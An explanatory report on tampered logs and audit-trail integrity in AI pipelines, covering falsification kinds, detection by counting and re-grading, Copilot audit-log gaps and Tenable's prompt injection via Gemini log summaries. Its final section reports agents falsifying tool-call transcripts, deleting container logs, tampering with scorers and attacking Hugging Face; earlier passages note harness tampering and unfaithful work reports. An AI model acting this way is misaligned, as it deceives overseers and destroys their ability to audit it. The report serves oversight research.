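# Tampered logs and audit-trail integrity in AI pipelines and multi-agent systems

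## What AI pipelines record and who relies on it

An AI pipeline is the series of steps an organisation takes to turn raw data into an AI system, test it and put it to use. At each step, software writes records, such as lists of training files, a model's test scores or the commands it ran for a customer. Engineers later use these records to find the causes of faults, and auditors, regulators and courts use them to establish what a system did and who is responsible for it. Audit-trail integrity means that the records are complete, accurate and unaltered. A tampered log is one in which someone has changed, removed or added entries to hide or distort events.

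Tampering with logs is an old problem in computer security. AI agents add to it, because a model that can run commands may also be able to access the files that record those commands.

### From data to deployment

The pipeline has four main stages. In data preparation, people and programs collect text, images or other material, filter it and remove duplicates. In training, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its output fits that data or earns good ratings. Evaluation tests the trained model against set criteria for success. In deployment, the organisation connects the model to users, instructions and tools, and watches how it performs.

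*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) sets out what an organisation should record at each stage of developing and deploying a model. Data records should cover the source, collection method, licence and resulting dataset version. Training records should hold enough of the configuration to repeat the run. Evaluation records should show what the organisation tested, with which data, and which limitations it knew of when it signed off. Deployment records need to include the model version in service, its instructions and settings, and who approved them.

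Ojewale and colleagues imagine a bank whose chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. To investigate, the bank needs to know which version of the model was running, under which settings, and whether anyone had pushed through an emergency change. But in many current deployments that information is scattered across experiment trackers (software that keeps the settings and results of training runs), the logs of automated software builds, configuration files and email threads.

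### Agents, harnesses and transcripts

An agent is an AI model that acts through tools. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) add in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* that an agent runs in a loop and decides for itself how to accomplish a task, whereas a chatbot mainly answers a user's requests. A tool is an external function, such as a web browser or a code executor. A tool call is the model's request to use a tool, including details such as which page to open or which command to run.

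The model only produces text, which can include a request to run a command. A surrounding program, called the harness or scaffold, reads the request, runs the command and captures the output. It then adds the output to the conversation and calls the model again, repeating the cycle until the model stops or reaches a limit. Tests of agents use another layer, the evaluation harness, which hands out the tasks, collects the grades and totals the results.

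The transcript is the step-by-step record of one such run. It contains the messages, the tool calls, the tool outputs and sometimes the model's written reasoning. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing agents by the developer Anthropic, separates the transcript from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the run ends. In the guide's example, an agent may end its transcript by saying it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

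A transcript contains the model's own account of what it is doing and the output of its tools, both recorded by the harness, the program that carries out the model's actions. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined sixteen agent frameworks and found that the harness was the only writer of the record in every one. The same program therefore carries out the actions and produces the evidence about them, which is often all a later auditor has.

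### Logs, audit trails and provenance records

A log is any time-ordered record of events that a system writes as it runs. A transcript is one kind of log. Others hold little more than timestamps, error codes and the amount of text a model has processed.

An audit trail is a set of logs that an organisation keeps so that someone who was not present can later establish what happened and who was responsible. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines an *audit log* only as a chronological record of system activities. The PCI Security Standards Council, which sets security rules for payment cards, treats "audit log" and "audit trail" as synonyms but requires the trail to be independently verifiable and sufficient to reconstruct a transaction from start to finish. Ojewale and colleagues also want it to be tamper-evident, meaning that later changes can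 be detected, though not prevented, and to include approvals and waivers as well as technical events. Much of what AI developers keep does not qualify as an audit trail under these stricter definitions.

A provenance record lists the sources of a piece of data, the steps that changed it, and who or what performed them. A log might show that an agent opened file A at 14:02 and wrote file B at 14:05, but not whether anything in B came from A. A provenance record states that link. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, make a similar distinction between the artifacts that a run leaves behind and the typed relations among them, which they represent as a graph. They also warn that a tool's output can influence a decision without justifying it, so even a correct link from source to result does not show that the source supports the result.

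### Accountability, auditability and auditing

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) separates three terms that people often use interchangeably. Accountability is the goal, and it means that an auditor can determine whether a system complied with policy and assign responsibility if it did not. A system has auditability if it produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence for an auditor to do this. Auditing is the process of reconstructing behaviour from that evidence and reaching a verdict.

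Nian and colleagues use the running example of a company's agent that reads customer records, drafts an email and sends it. The next day, the recipient reports that the email disclosed information it should not have. The company can start an audit at once, but what the audit can establish depends on choices the company made earlier. If policy required a human to approve such emails and the log has no field for approvals, the auditor cannot tell whether the agent complied, however many other events the log contains. Nian and colleagues divide auditability into five conditions, with the other four resting on the integrity of the evidence, and conclude that no agent system can be accountable without auditability.

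Good records are not enough for accountability. As Ojewale and colleagues use the term, accountability also requires identifiable people, a body that can question them, and the possibility of consequences. A company can keep an excellent audit trail that no outsider ever sees.

### Who writes, stores and reads each record

The records differ in who controls them, and this matters more for their value as evidence than their format does.

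| Record | Writer | Usual location | Main readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data and training records | Data and engineering teams, through tracking software | Experiment trackers, version control | Developers, internal reviewers |
| Transcript of an agent's run | The harness | Storage of the organisation that runs the agent | Evaluators, automated scanners, investigators |
| Evaluation log with scores | The evaluation harness, with verdicts from a scorer | The evaluator's disk or cloud storage | The lab and those to whom it reports |
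| Copy of each call to the model | The company that serves the model | That company's servers, often for a limited time | The provider; investigators on request |
| Deployment settings and approvals | Engineers and managers | Configuration files, build logs, email | Risk and compliance staff, regulators |
| Log files inside the agent's working environment | Programs that run there, the agent's own included | The same environment | The agent, engineers fixing faults |

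The integrity of evaluation logs can depend largely on ordinary file permissions. By default, Inspect, a testing tool from the UK AI Security Institute, writes a log for each evaluation to a "logs" folder in the current working directory, according to UK AISI's *Log Files*. The log contains every test item with its input, output, target and score, along with the overall results. Evaluators sometimes have good reason to change a score, such as a bug in the grading model, and Inspect has a function that makes the change and records the old value, the editor's name and the reason. But users can also load a log, edit it and write it back to the file with the same library, so the history of changes is reliable only if everyone who edits a score uses the score-editing function.

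Few people read these files from beginning to end. Evaluators sample them, search them for phrases, or ask another language model about them. Dubois and colleagues describe a test on hacking challenges with unexpectedly low scores. When they read the low-scoring transcripts, they found that agents had declined key steps as "too dangerous" or had stopped halfway. Anyone who saw only the scores would have taken them as a measure of ability. A keyword search for refusals missed many cases because the models worded their refusals in different ways.

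Outside investigators have fewer records to work from. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) point out in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that developers and deployers may hold system details and written reasoning that users and other outsiders cannot see. Public incident databases, which draw on news reports and voluntary submissions, do not contain this information.

The provider's copy of the model calls is valuable because the harness did not write it. On one set of 84 runs, Dai and colleagues found that the provider's stored copy of every call matched, byte for byte, a ledger they kept outside the harness. UK AISI's Inspect supports this kind of comparison by recording the identifier of every request to several major providers, so users can ask the provider about a particular request. By default, Inspect itself saves the full text of only the first few calls to each model and of calls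 that fail. The provider may no longer have the text of a call when a user asks for it. Ezell and colleagues report that, as of 2025, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years where it detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements under which they would store nothing by default.

### The authoritative copy

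Several records of the same events can exist, and they may disagree. An agent usually works inside a container, a closed-off environment with its own files, where programs leave traces such as a command history or a local log. In a well-separated system, the harness sends each command into the container and records the command and its output in a transcript outside, in storage that the agent has no permission to change. If the agent deletes the local log, the transcript is unaffected. The authoritative copy is the one that investigators, or the scorer in a test, treat as the record of what happened.

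The distinction mattered in July 2026, when a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during testing. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes agents that realised they could edit or delete logs inside their own containers. The agents also concluded, correctly in the investigators' view, that those logs were "not the real source of truth". The investigators worked from transcripts that OpenAI supplied. If they had relied on files recovered from the containers, any logs deleted there would have been missing from their evidence.

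The set-up determines whether an agent can reach a copy of the log. Inspect's default folder is a reasonable place for a log when the agent's tools run in a separate container. If the tools run on the same machine and under the same user account as Inspect, the agent may be able to write to the file that its evaluators will read. Separate storage protects only against edits made after a result is logged. An agent that gains control of the process that returns tool output can send the harness a false result, which the harness will record like any other.

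### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of practically any length into a short string of fixed length, called a digest. The same file always gives the same digest, and changing "120" to "150" somewhere in a long report will almost certainly give a different one. *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (Dang, 2012), the US government standard published by NIST, describes these functions as secure because finding a file that matches a given digest, or two different files with the same digest, is computationally infeasible. They are used to detect whether a message has changed since its digest was generated. However, an intruder who alters a file can also compute a new digest for it, so the original digest has to be stored somewhere the intruder cannot reach.

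A digital signature closes part of that gap with a pair of keys. The signer keeps one key private and publishes the other. To sign a file, the signer computes its digest and combines it with the private key to produce the signature. A recipient computes the digest of the received copy and uses the public key to check it against the signature. NIST's *Secure Hash Standard* (1993) explains that if anyone has changed the file since it was signed, the check will almost certainly fail. An intruder without the private key cannot make a new signature that passes. According to Nian and colleagues, the advantage is that a third party can verify a signed record without relying on the system that produced it. A valid signature ties a file to a key, but it doesn't show that the file's contents are true.

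### A test of 200 tasks

Suppose a lab tests a model on 200 tasks and divides the work among three agents. The first attempts the tasks, and its harness writes 200 transcripts. The second, the scorer, reviews each attempt and records a pass or a fail. The third reads the 200 verdicts and writes a summary for the lab's managers. An orchestrator assigns work to the agents and passes messages between them. The work the first agent left behind meets the criteria on 120 tasks, so the true pass rate is 60%.

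The summary gives a manager one number, 60%, based on 200 verdicts, each with its own transcript and set of finished files. That number can be correct even when some of the verdicts are wrong, because a task wrongly passed and another wrongly failed cancel out in the total. Even if nobody has altered the records, a reader cannot check the number unless the summary identifies the verdicts it counted and the version of the tasks behind them. Anyone who means to rely on the 60% therefore needs to know whether the record is true and unaltered, and whether a reader can trace the result to its sources.

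## How omitted, altered or invented entries change a result

Someone who wants to change the 60% pass rate in the 200-task test can remove, alter or invent verdicts. Each method shifts the total by a different amount, and a check that detects one may miss another.

### Kinds of falsification

MITRE's public catalogue of attack methods includes a standard definition of log tampering, *CAPEC-268*, which covers attackers who inject, manipulate, delete or forge log entries to mislead an audit or cover their tracks. Dai and colleagues divide the errors in agents' records into omissions, rewrites and fabrications. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which proposes a design for agents' logs, adds reordering and equivocation, in which an attacker shows different versions of the log to different readers. False attribution and burying an event in noise also matter with AI agents.

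| Kind | State of the record | Example in the 200-task test |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | An event has no entry | Some failed attempts have no verdict |
| Rewriting | An entry differs from the event | A fail appears as a pass |
| Fabrication | An entry describes an event that never happened | A pass for a task that no agent attempted |
| Reordering or backdating | Entries have the wrong sequence or time | A manager's approval from Thursday carries Tuesday's date |
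| False attribution | An entry names the wrong agent, tool or person | The scorer's commands appear as the first agent's work |
| Burying in noise | True entries hide an important one by their number | One forbidden command among 100,000 routine ones |

Backdating an approval leaves the pass rate at 60%, but it can change who is held responsible by making an unapproved deployment look approved.

False attribution can happen by accident. To check whether an agent reached the right end state, some graders replay the correct actions in the same simulated environment that the agent used. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) found that the replayed actions had ended up in the agent's list of actions in 68% of 2,334 records of airline tasks. Anyone reading those records would credit the agent with correct steps that the grader had performed.

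Burying an entry among many others works because reviewers read samples. A reviewer who picks 50 entries at random from a log of 1,000 has a 5% chance of seeing any given entry. If an agent pads the log to 100,000 entries, the chance falls to 0.05%, even though every entry is true and none is missing.

### When the change happens

A record can go wrong before the event reaches the logger, while the logger writes the entry, in storage, or when someone reads and summarises the log. The stage determines which comparison can reveal the problem. Comparing the log with a backup copy, for example, can reveal only changes made in storage.

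Datadog's *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) describes how conversations with an agent could go unrecorded. The audit log in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, recorded conversations only for users who had signed in. Someone with editing rights could have removed an agent's sign-in requirement, switched off its separate conversation log, and then questioned the agent anonymously without creating an entry they would later need to delete.

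An entry can be falsified as it is written. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) studies agents that rewrite their own harness to improve their performance. In its illustration, most of a proposed change is harmless, but two lines replace the overall accuracy with 1.0 just before the program saves it. The saved file is wrong from the start, so a later check for alterations finds none.

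Wang and colleagues classify such changes by the part of the harness where they occur and by the obligation that fails, such as fidelity to the event or completeness. They then had a language model audit the published runs of several systems. For DGM, a self-improving coding agent, about 30% of the 166 findings concerned the code that records versions, results or decisions, and about 22% concerned missing items. In a calibration test, the auditing model found about 75% of the tampering edits the researchers had planted and wrongly flagged about 6% of the harmless edits.

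The most familiar changes are those made to stored entries, and agents' logs are often poorly protected against them. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), most agents write to a simple log file that malicious add-ons or tools can overwrite, whereas operating systems offer append-only files and strict permissions. *Agent Flight Recorder* explains that good storage can preserve entries written before an attacker takes over the machine but cannot guarantee that later ones are true.

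The last stage, reporting, is easy to overlook because the log itself may be perfect. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compared 5,115 coding sessions with the agents' reports and found that the average report mentioned 9.4% of the logged actions. Some omission is unavoidable, as the median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims, but a manager who reads only the report will not learn about most of what the agent did. Reports can also contain false statements. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) reviews earlier research in which developers complained that agents claimed actions they had not performed, success they had not achieved, or wider coverage than they had delivered.

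### Three changes to the 200-task result

The table shows how three falsifications change the true result of 120 passes and 80 failures, and which simple checks apply to each.

| Change | Recorded result | Pass rate | A check that exposes it | A check that can miss it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 of 200 | 60% | – | – |
| Delete 50 failures | 120 of 150 | 80% | Counting the tasks that started | Re-grading a sample |
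| Relabel 20 failures as passes | 140 of 200 | 70% | Re-grading a sample | Counting the tasks that started |
| Add 100 invented passes | 220 of 300 | 73% | Counting started tasks, or re-running | Re-grading, if the forged files are good |

Relabelling a failure as a pass raises the pass rate more per entry than deleting a failure or inventing a pass, because it adds a pass and removes a failure at once. In a log of 200 verdicts with a 60% pass rate, a forger has to relabel 20 failures, delete 29 failures or invent 67 passes to raise the rate to at least 70%.

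An auditor can detect the deletions by counting, because the orchestrator assigned 200 tasks and the summary covers 150. The count of assigned tasks has to come from a record that the forger could not edit. Re-grading finds nothing wrong, since all 150 remaining verdicts are correct. Re-running the same 150 tasks doesn't help much either, because the model will probably pass most of the tasks it passed before. Only re-running all 200 would bring the rate back towards 60%, and the auditor needs the original task list to do that.

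Relabelling leaves the count at 200, so the auditor has to check the work itself. Of the 140 recorded passes, 20 are false. A random sample of 10 recorded passes has about an 80% chance of including at least one false pass, and a sample of 20 has about a 96% chance. A changed verdict is evidence of relabelling only if the auditor uses the same criteria and environment as the original scorer. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* reports that scores for unchanged runs on τ²-bench, a test of customer-service agents, moved when the criteria were new or the environment was rebuilt without the simulated user's tools. The scores moved by between −7 and +2.5 points on airline tasks and by as much as −82 points on telecom tasks.

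Counting also exposes the 100 invented passes, because there are 300 verdicts for 200 assigned tasks. If the lab has kept no list of assignments, it can run the model on the extra tasks. If these are as hard as the others, the model should pass about 60 of them instead of all 100. Re-grading is less useful here, because transcripts and output files that are forged convincingly will deserve a pass.

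Re-running is also a limited check because an agent's results vary from run to run. If chance alone decided each task, the difference between two honest runs of 200 tasks would have a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. A re-run that gives 60% would then be only moderate evidence against a reported 70%, but strong evidence against a reported 80%.

A careful forger can delete some entries and invent others. Replacing 50 failures with 50 invented passes under the same task names raises the result from 120 of 200 (60%) to 170 of 200 (85%), while the number of verdicts and the list of tasks stay the same. Counting the verdicts won't expose this forgery, so the auditor has to re-run those tasks or find the original output files.

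### Missing runs and the denominator

Honest evaluators also leave out runs, because servers fail and connections drop. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) analyses Terminal-Bench, a test of agents that work through a command line, and keeps only runs that ended in a pass, a wrong answer or a timeout. It filters out infrastructure errors, which made up roughly 27% of the original runs. The paper discloses this exclusion and gives a reason for it, but the figure shows how many runs can go uncounted without any tampering.

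*Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents speed up software, lists its unscored runs with reasons, so readers can check how it chose the scored ones. The 768 scored runs consist of three attempts by each of eight agents at each of 32 tasks. The unscored runs include 215 in which the connection to the model failed, 108 that were cancelled and 65 that were valid but not among the three most recent. The benchmark selected runs by status and completion time, never by score. Without that rule, an evaluator could keep the best three attempts and discard the rest, which would have the same effect as deleting failures.

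Another approach is to report coverage, which *From Evidence to Action* (2026) defines as scored runs divided by planned runs. In its additional experiments on tool-using agents, coverage was 99.47% (2,062 of 2,073 runs). The altered 200-task summary would have 75% coverage, so a reader could work out that the true pass rate lies between 60%, if all 50 missing attempts failed, and 85%, if they all passed.

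The rules for excluding runs also affect what an agent can gain by causing damage. *InfraBench* (2026), a test of agents that manage computer networks and servers, gives a run zero if it leaves the environment too damaged to grade. If it repeated such runs instead, an agent that was about to fail could get another attempt by breaking its environment.

### Deliberate and accidental loss

Logs lose entries for many ordinary reasons. A program may crash before it has written its last events to disk. Some systems record only a sample of events to save money, or cut long entries short. A software update may change the log's format, so the program that reads it skips lines it no longer recognises. Over more than two weeks in September 2024, Microsoft lost some of its customers' security logs because of a bug in its internal monitoring software. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the loss affected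 several security products and that Microsoft reversed a service change to stop it.

Accidents can lower a score as well as raise it. In many interactive tests, the grader starts only when the agent or simulated user ends the conversation in a specific way. If a harness ends it differently, the grader may never run. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* reports that the missing grade is usually recorded as a failure.

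An auditor often cannot tell from the log alone whether an entry is missing by accident or by intent, because a deleted entry and an entry lost in a crash can leave exactly the same file. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) makes the argument formally. Suppose that in one case an agent broke a rule and the operator left the action out, and in another the agent never broke the rule. If the operator submits the same validly signed entries in both cases, an auditor cannot tell from them which case is real. The same holds for a hash chain, which links each entry to the one before it.

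Even careful readers miss many altered records. Dai and colleagues altered one item in each of 115 records and asked AI models and people to identify the altered copies. One of the best models flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the originals. The human panel flagged 37% and 10%, respectively.

If the auditor has a second source, the pattern of the loss can offer a clue to its cause. A fault that removed 50 of the 200 verdicts at random would remove about 30 passes and 20 failures, leaving the pass rate near 60%. If the second source shows that all 50 missing verdicts were failures, random loss is practically impossible. But that doesn't prove intent. Long, difficult runs are more likely to fail and more likely to hit a time limit or run out of memory, so a crash can remove failures selectively.

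### The gap in Copilot's audit log

Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant that can find and summarise an organisation's files, should leave an entry in the customer's audit log when it opens a file for a user. On July 4, 2025, Zack Korman, chief technology officer of the security-training company Pistachio, was trying to generate log entries to test a Pistachio feature when he noticed that Copilot sometimes summarised a file without leaving one. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* explains that a user could also prevent the entry on purpose by asking for the answer in a certain form.

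Korman reported the problem immediately. By July 10 Copilot's behaviour had changed, and Microsoft scheduled the full fix for August 17. Microsoft rated the flaw "important", not "critical", and didn't give it a CVE number, the identifier the industry uses to publish vulnerabilities. On August 14 the company told Korman it had no plans to inform customers.

Microsoft's first explanation was that customers did not need to take any action, which conflicted with its *Toward greater transparency* (2024). That policy promised CVE numbers for critical flaws in cloud services whether or not customers had to act. Microsoft's later explanation, that the flaw was not critical, fits the policy, as Korman accepted. His objection to the silence is still a good one because the fix corrected future entries but could not restore missing ones. Customers who rely on old logs in a lawsuit or privacy investigation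 had reason to know about the gap. Heise's *AI assistant* reports that another researcher, Michael Bargury, described the problem at a security conference in August 2024, so the gaps may go back at least a year.

Neither Pistachio nor heise gives the internal cause of the omission. Copilot may have failed to report the event, or the logging service may have dropped it afterwards. Intent is also uncertain, because the flaw looks like an ordinary software fault, but an employee who knew about it could have used it to read files unnoticed, and the log would look the same. Korman could detect the gap because he knew what he had asked Copilot to open. This knowledge served the same purpose as the list of 200 assigned tasks, but a customer who had only the log had nothing to check it against.

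A similar fault in Microsoft's Copilot Studio shows that even the vendor may struggle to find the cause. Datadog reported in September 2025 that four kinds of administrative change left no log entry, including changes to an agent's sign-in and logging settings. Microsoft fixed all four by October. In later tests, the log again recorded two of them only occasionally or not at all, and in March 2026 Microsoft said its engineers could not reproduce the problem.

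### Planted text in logs that Gemini summarised

Google's Gemini Cloud Assist can explain and summarise customers' cloud logs. *The Trifecta*, published by the security company Tenable in September 2025, describes how an outsider could influence those summaries. Web services commonly log a short text that identifies a visitor's software, and the visitor can put anything there. Tenable's researchers wrote an instruction to Gemini in this field. When a simulated victim asked about the log entry, Gemini followed the instruction and included the researchers' message, with a link to a phishing page, in its explanation. The display hid the planted text unless the user opened an extra panel. An attacker would not have needed an account with the service.

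Tenable reported the vulnerability to Google on December 19, 2024, according to its *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Gemini Cloud Assist Prompt Injection Vulnerability*. Google confirmed the finding two weeks later, paid a reward, and said on March 5, 2025 that it had fixed the problem. Log summaries no longer display clickable links. SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Gemini AI Hacks Involving Poisoned Logs, Search Results* also reported the fix. Removing the links blocks the phishing attack that Tenable demonstrated, but it would not by itself stop planted text from changing the wording of a summary.

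This case fits the classification only if the log and its summary are treated separately. The log entry accurately recorded text that a visitor had sent, and nobody altered it afterwards. The false content appeared when the log was read, so checking the stored file would have found nothing wrong. Tenable showed that an attacker could add a message to a summary. It did not show that an attacker could make a summary omit an event, although the same weakness might allow it. In the 200-task test, the agent that writes the managers' summary would be exposed to this risk if the verdicts quoted text from the first agent's transcripts.

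### Lawful redaction

Privacy law or a contract may require an organisation to leave passwords, medical details and private messages out of its logs. OWASP's *A09:2021* (2021), part of a widely used list of security risks in web applications, puts omitting information that matters for security and writing sensitive information into a log in the same category of faults. Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365* explains that Microsoft designed its audit log to record data about each Copilot interaction without the text of the prompt or the response, for privacy and security reasons. An investigator can learn from the log that Copilot opened a file, but not what it wrote in its response.

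Redaction of this kind is not falsification if readers can tell what is missing. An organisation can remove a customer's name from a transcript, leave a note of what was removed, by whom and under which rule, and still count the verdict on the task. If confidentiality requires the lab to withhold 50 whole tasks, it can list them as withheld, and readers can calculate the range from 60% to 85%. Silently deleting the same 50 tasks and reporting 80% would mislead readers, even if the lab had a lawful reason to keep them all secret.

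### True sentences that mislead

A summary can also mislead when every statement in it is true. Suppose the third agent writes that the model "passed 120 tasks, including every task in data cleaning" and that "some failures followed tool errors". A manager reading this would not learn that the model failed 80 tasks. Counting, re-grading and re-running would all confirm the verdicts, because the verdicts are correct.

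Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026), in *JANUS*, measured a subtler form of this. They gave 12 language-model configurations 160 invented scenarios, each with three facts in favour of a decision and three against it. Each model wrote one neutral summary and one on behalf of an institution with a goal, such as persuading people to buy a financial product. The models included about 99% of the facts in both versions. But when given a goal, they put favourable facts before unfavourable ones about 11 percentage points more often, and all 12 configurations shifted their wording towards the goal. A check that only confirms each fact is present would miss most of this distortion. The scenarios were artificial, and legal ones produced almost no distortion, so the size of the effect in real audit summaries is unknown.

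Missing facts are hard to detect because, as Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) point out in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, an omission leaves no passage in the summary to inspect. Their method replaces one fact in the source with alternatives and uses a language model to measure how much less likely the existing summary becomes. The drop should be large if the summary covers the fact. On 80 pairs of meeting summaries, the method scored 0.779 with one language model at ranking the summary that covered the fact above the one that omitted it, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is good enough to help choose which summaries a person should check, but too weak to certify that a summary is complete.

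A fixed reporting format is more effective for pass rates. *ETA* (2026), which describes a system for agents that perform physical tasks, requires evaluators to set the exclusion rules and the denominator before they see any results, and to report the numerator and denominator with every rate. Under such a rule, the third agent would have to write "120 of 200", whatever else it emphasised.

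## Evidence that AI agents tamper with their own records

Evidence that AI agents alter their own records, rather than just write one-sided summaries of them, is recent, and most of it comes from one incident in July 2026. A catalogue of agent misconduct from June 2026 contained many cases of concealment but no successful erasure.

### METR's catalogue in June 2026

In June 2026, METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* listed 44 cases in which agents had taken steps clearly against their users' intentions. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI agents can do, scores each case for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope) and deception (the steps it took to avoid detection or conceal its actions).

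In 25 of the 44 cases, the agent both overreached and deceived to some degree. In 5, it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent took effective steps to disable a monitor or erase evidence from its transcript or other logs, so routine monitoring, if applied, could have caught all 44 cases.

The cases come from three sources. METR found 18 while testing the abilities of models that companies had shared with it. It chose them from more than 100 solutions it judged to be cheating, keeping those that looked most interesting in a quick review. Another 24 come from public documents, which a language model searched for incidents described in enough detail to grade. Companies taking part in METR's risk assessment supplied the last two anonymously. METR left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, and it believes most of the 24 public cases happened in real use.

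Twenty-one of the 24 public cases come from Anthropic's system cards, the reports a developer publishes about a new model's abilities and behaviour. Claude Mythos Preview accounts for 13, Claude Opus 4.7 for 7 and Claude Opus 4.6 for 1. The other three cases come from an OpenAI blog post. These numbers partly reflect how much each company publishes, so they don't reliably show which company's models misbehave most.

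METR divides each scale into four tiers by how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. In the lowest tier, the agent stays within the bounds of its task. In higher tiers, it subverts routine security or monitoring, and in the top tier it resists an active human investigation or an attempt to shut it down. Claude Opus 4.7 then ranks the incidents within each tier. Seven of the incidents involve that same model, so small differences in rank deserve little weight.

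The catalogue's 44 cases are good evidence that agents sometimes hide what they do, but they cannot show how often, because nobody knows how many runs they came from. The catalogue would also miss any case in which an agent successfully erased the evidence, since METR and the companies would have nothing to report. It is therefore only weak evidence that agents cannot hide their actions well. METR acknowledges that it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not report or did not catch.

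### The attack on Hugging Face

On August 26, 2026, OpenAI, whose agents carried out the July attack, published a technical report on the incident. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, published their investigation the same day. Their staff had spent six days at OpenAI's offices. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, but OpenAI drew on their findings, so the accounts are only partly independent.

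The agents' habit of working together began during training. In May, an agent that needed a missing file left a note asking others to upload it, using an internal store of software packages that OpenAI provided so agents could install programs. Other agents found such notes and added their own. On June 26, agents gained administrator rights over the store. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity evaluation, but the on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. On July 4, the store failed under the volume of the agents' activity. OpenAI took it offline, blocked the weakness it had found, and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on July 7.

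The evaluation was ExploitGym, which tests whether an agent can attack a program through one specified weakness. The agent proves it succeeded by retrieving a secret piece of data called a "flag". OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents without the safeguards it uses in its products, and gave some of them budgets large enough to run for days. Many of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI reports that 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another.

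On July 8 the agents found a new way to exchange messages through the package store. By July 13 about 1,200 of them had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours they had worked out how to derive the flag for any task without attacking the program. On July 10 one agent found Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed online. The next day agents were running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. They then downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator-level access to parts of the company's systems. About 700 agents joined the attack.

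Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on July 13 and disclosed an intrusion three days later. OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own agents on July 20, a day after an alert about activity inside its own systems, and made the connection public on July 21. METR estimates that about 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public. OpenAI had trained the research model to be highly persistent and to collaborate with other agents.

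### What the agents falsified

The agents kept working after they could derive the flags because they thought a flag alone would not be enough. They had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check their transcripts and fail anyone who had obtained a flag another way. An agent that had seen its flag too early called itself "poisoned" because it believed its transcript would disqualify it. Altering transcripts became one of the agents' main projects, alongside tampering with the scorer and replacing the programs they were supposed to attack. Much of their interest in Hugging Face came from the same worry, as most of the agents that joined the attack hoped to learn how the scorer worked.

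The investigators studied about 1,300 transcripts, using GPT-5.6 Sol to do most of the reading. At least 20% of the agents expressed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier estimates with looser criteria were about 50%, but these also counted some other ways of tampering with the scorer. At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained falsified tool calls.

| Record | What agents tried to do | What METR found |
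|---|---|---|
| Tool calls, as the harness recorded them | Make the transcript show a false command or output | Success in at least 96 transcripts, all in small tests |
| Earlier entries in the authoritative transcript | Remove signs that they had seen the flag | Frequent attempts, no known success |
| Log files inside the agent's container | Edit or delete them | Success, with no effect on the authoritative transcript |
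| Messages on the shared board | Edit or delete them | Some attempts, no known success |
| The agent's written reasoning | No known attempt | No evidence of manipulation |

In one of the tests, the transcript shows a command that should have printed "REAL" and then paused. The recorded output is "SPOOFTEST", and it came back immediately, because the command shown had never run. The agent then celebrated the result in its reasoning. METR describes all the falsified calls it saw as easy to notice. The agents' preparations were also visible in the transcripts, so a reader who followed a run from the beginning could see that an agent was about to falsify something, although the transcript after that point was harder to trust.

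These entries were already false when the harness wrote them, so sealing the finished file would only have preserved the false output. No agent is known to have changed an entry in the authoritative transcript afterwards. Changing past entries was the poisoned agents' main goal in tampering, because falsifying new output does not remove evidence already recorded. Some agents deleted the local logs in their containers even though they had identified these as non-authoritative copies, and one gave the reason that "perhaps deletion helps".

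OpenAI reports that models sometimes tried to erase or tamper with their outputs and message logs, but that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately see. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding that agents got false information into the 96 transcripts, which OpenAI supplied as the record of the runs. Both could be true if OpenAI meant only that nobody changed an entry after it was written, or if its graders and monitors use a different log. If OpenAI meant that the agents never got false information into the transcripts, METR's finding is better supported, because it rests on specific entries that contradict the commands beside them.

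The project was well organised. More than 15% of the assignments that one leading coordinator gave to other agents were about altering transcripts. At least a dozen agents helped develop the methods, and nearly a hundred reproduced the results. By the end of July 9, at least 30 transcripts contained falsified output. At that stage the agents could add false text to a real result, and by July 11 they could also hide the real result. Failed experiments appear to have crashed some agents' runs or left the agents unable to use their tools. Individual agents could copy working code from the message board instead of discovering for themselves how to falsify their records.

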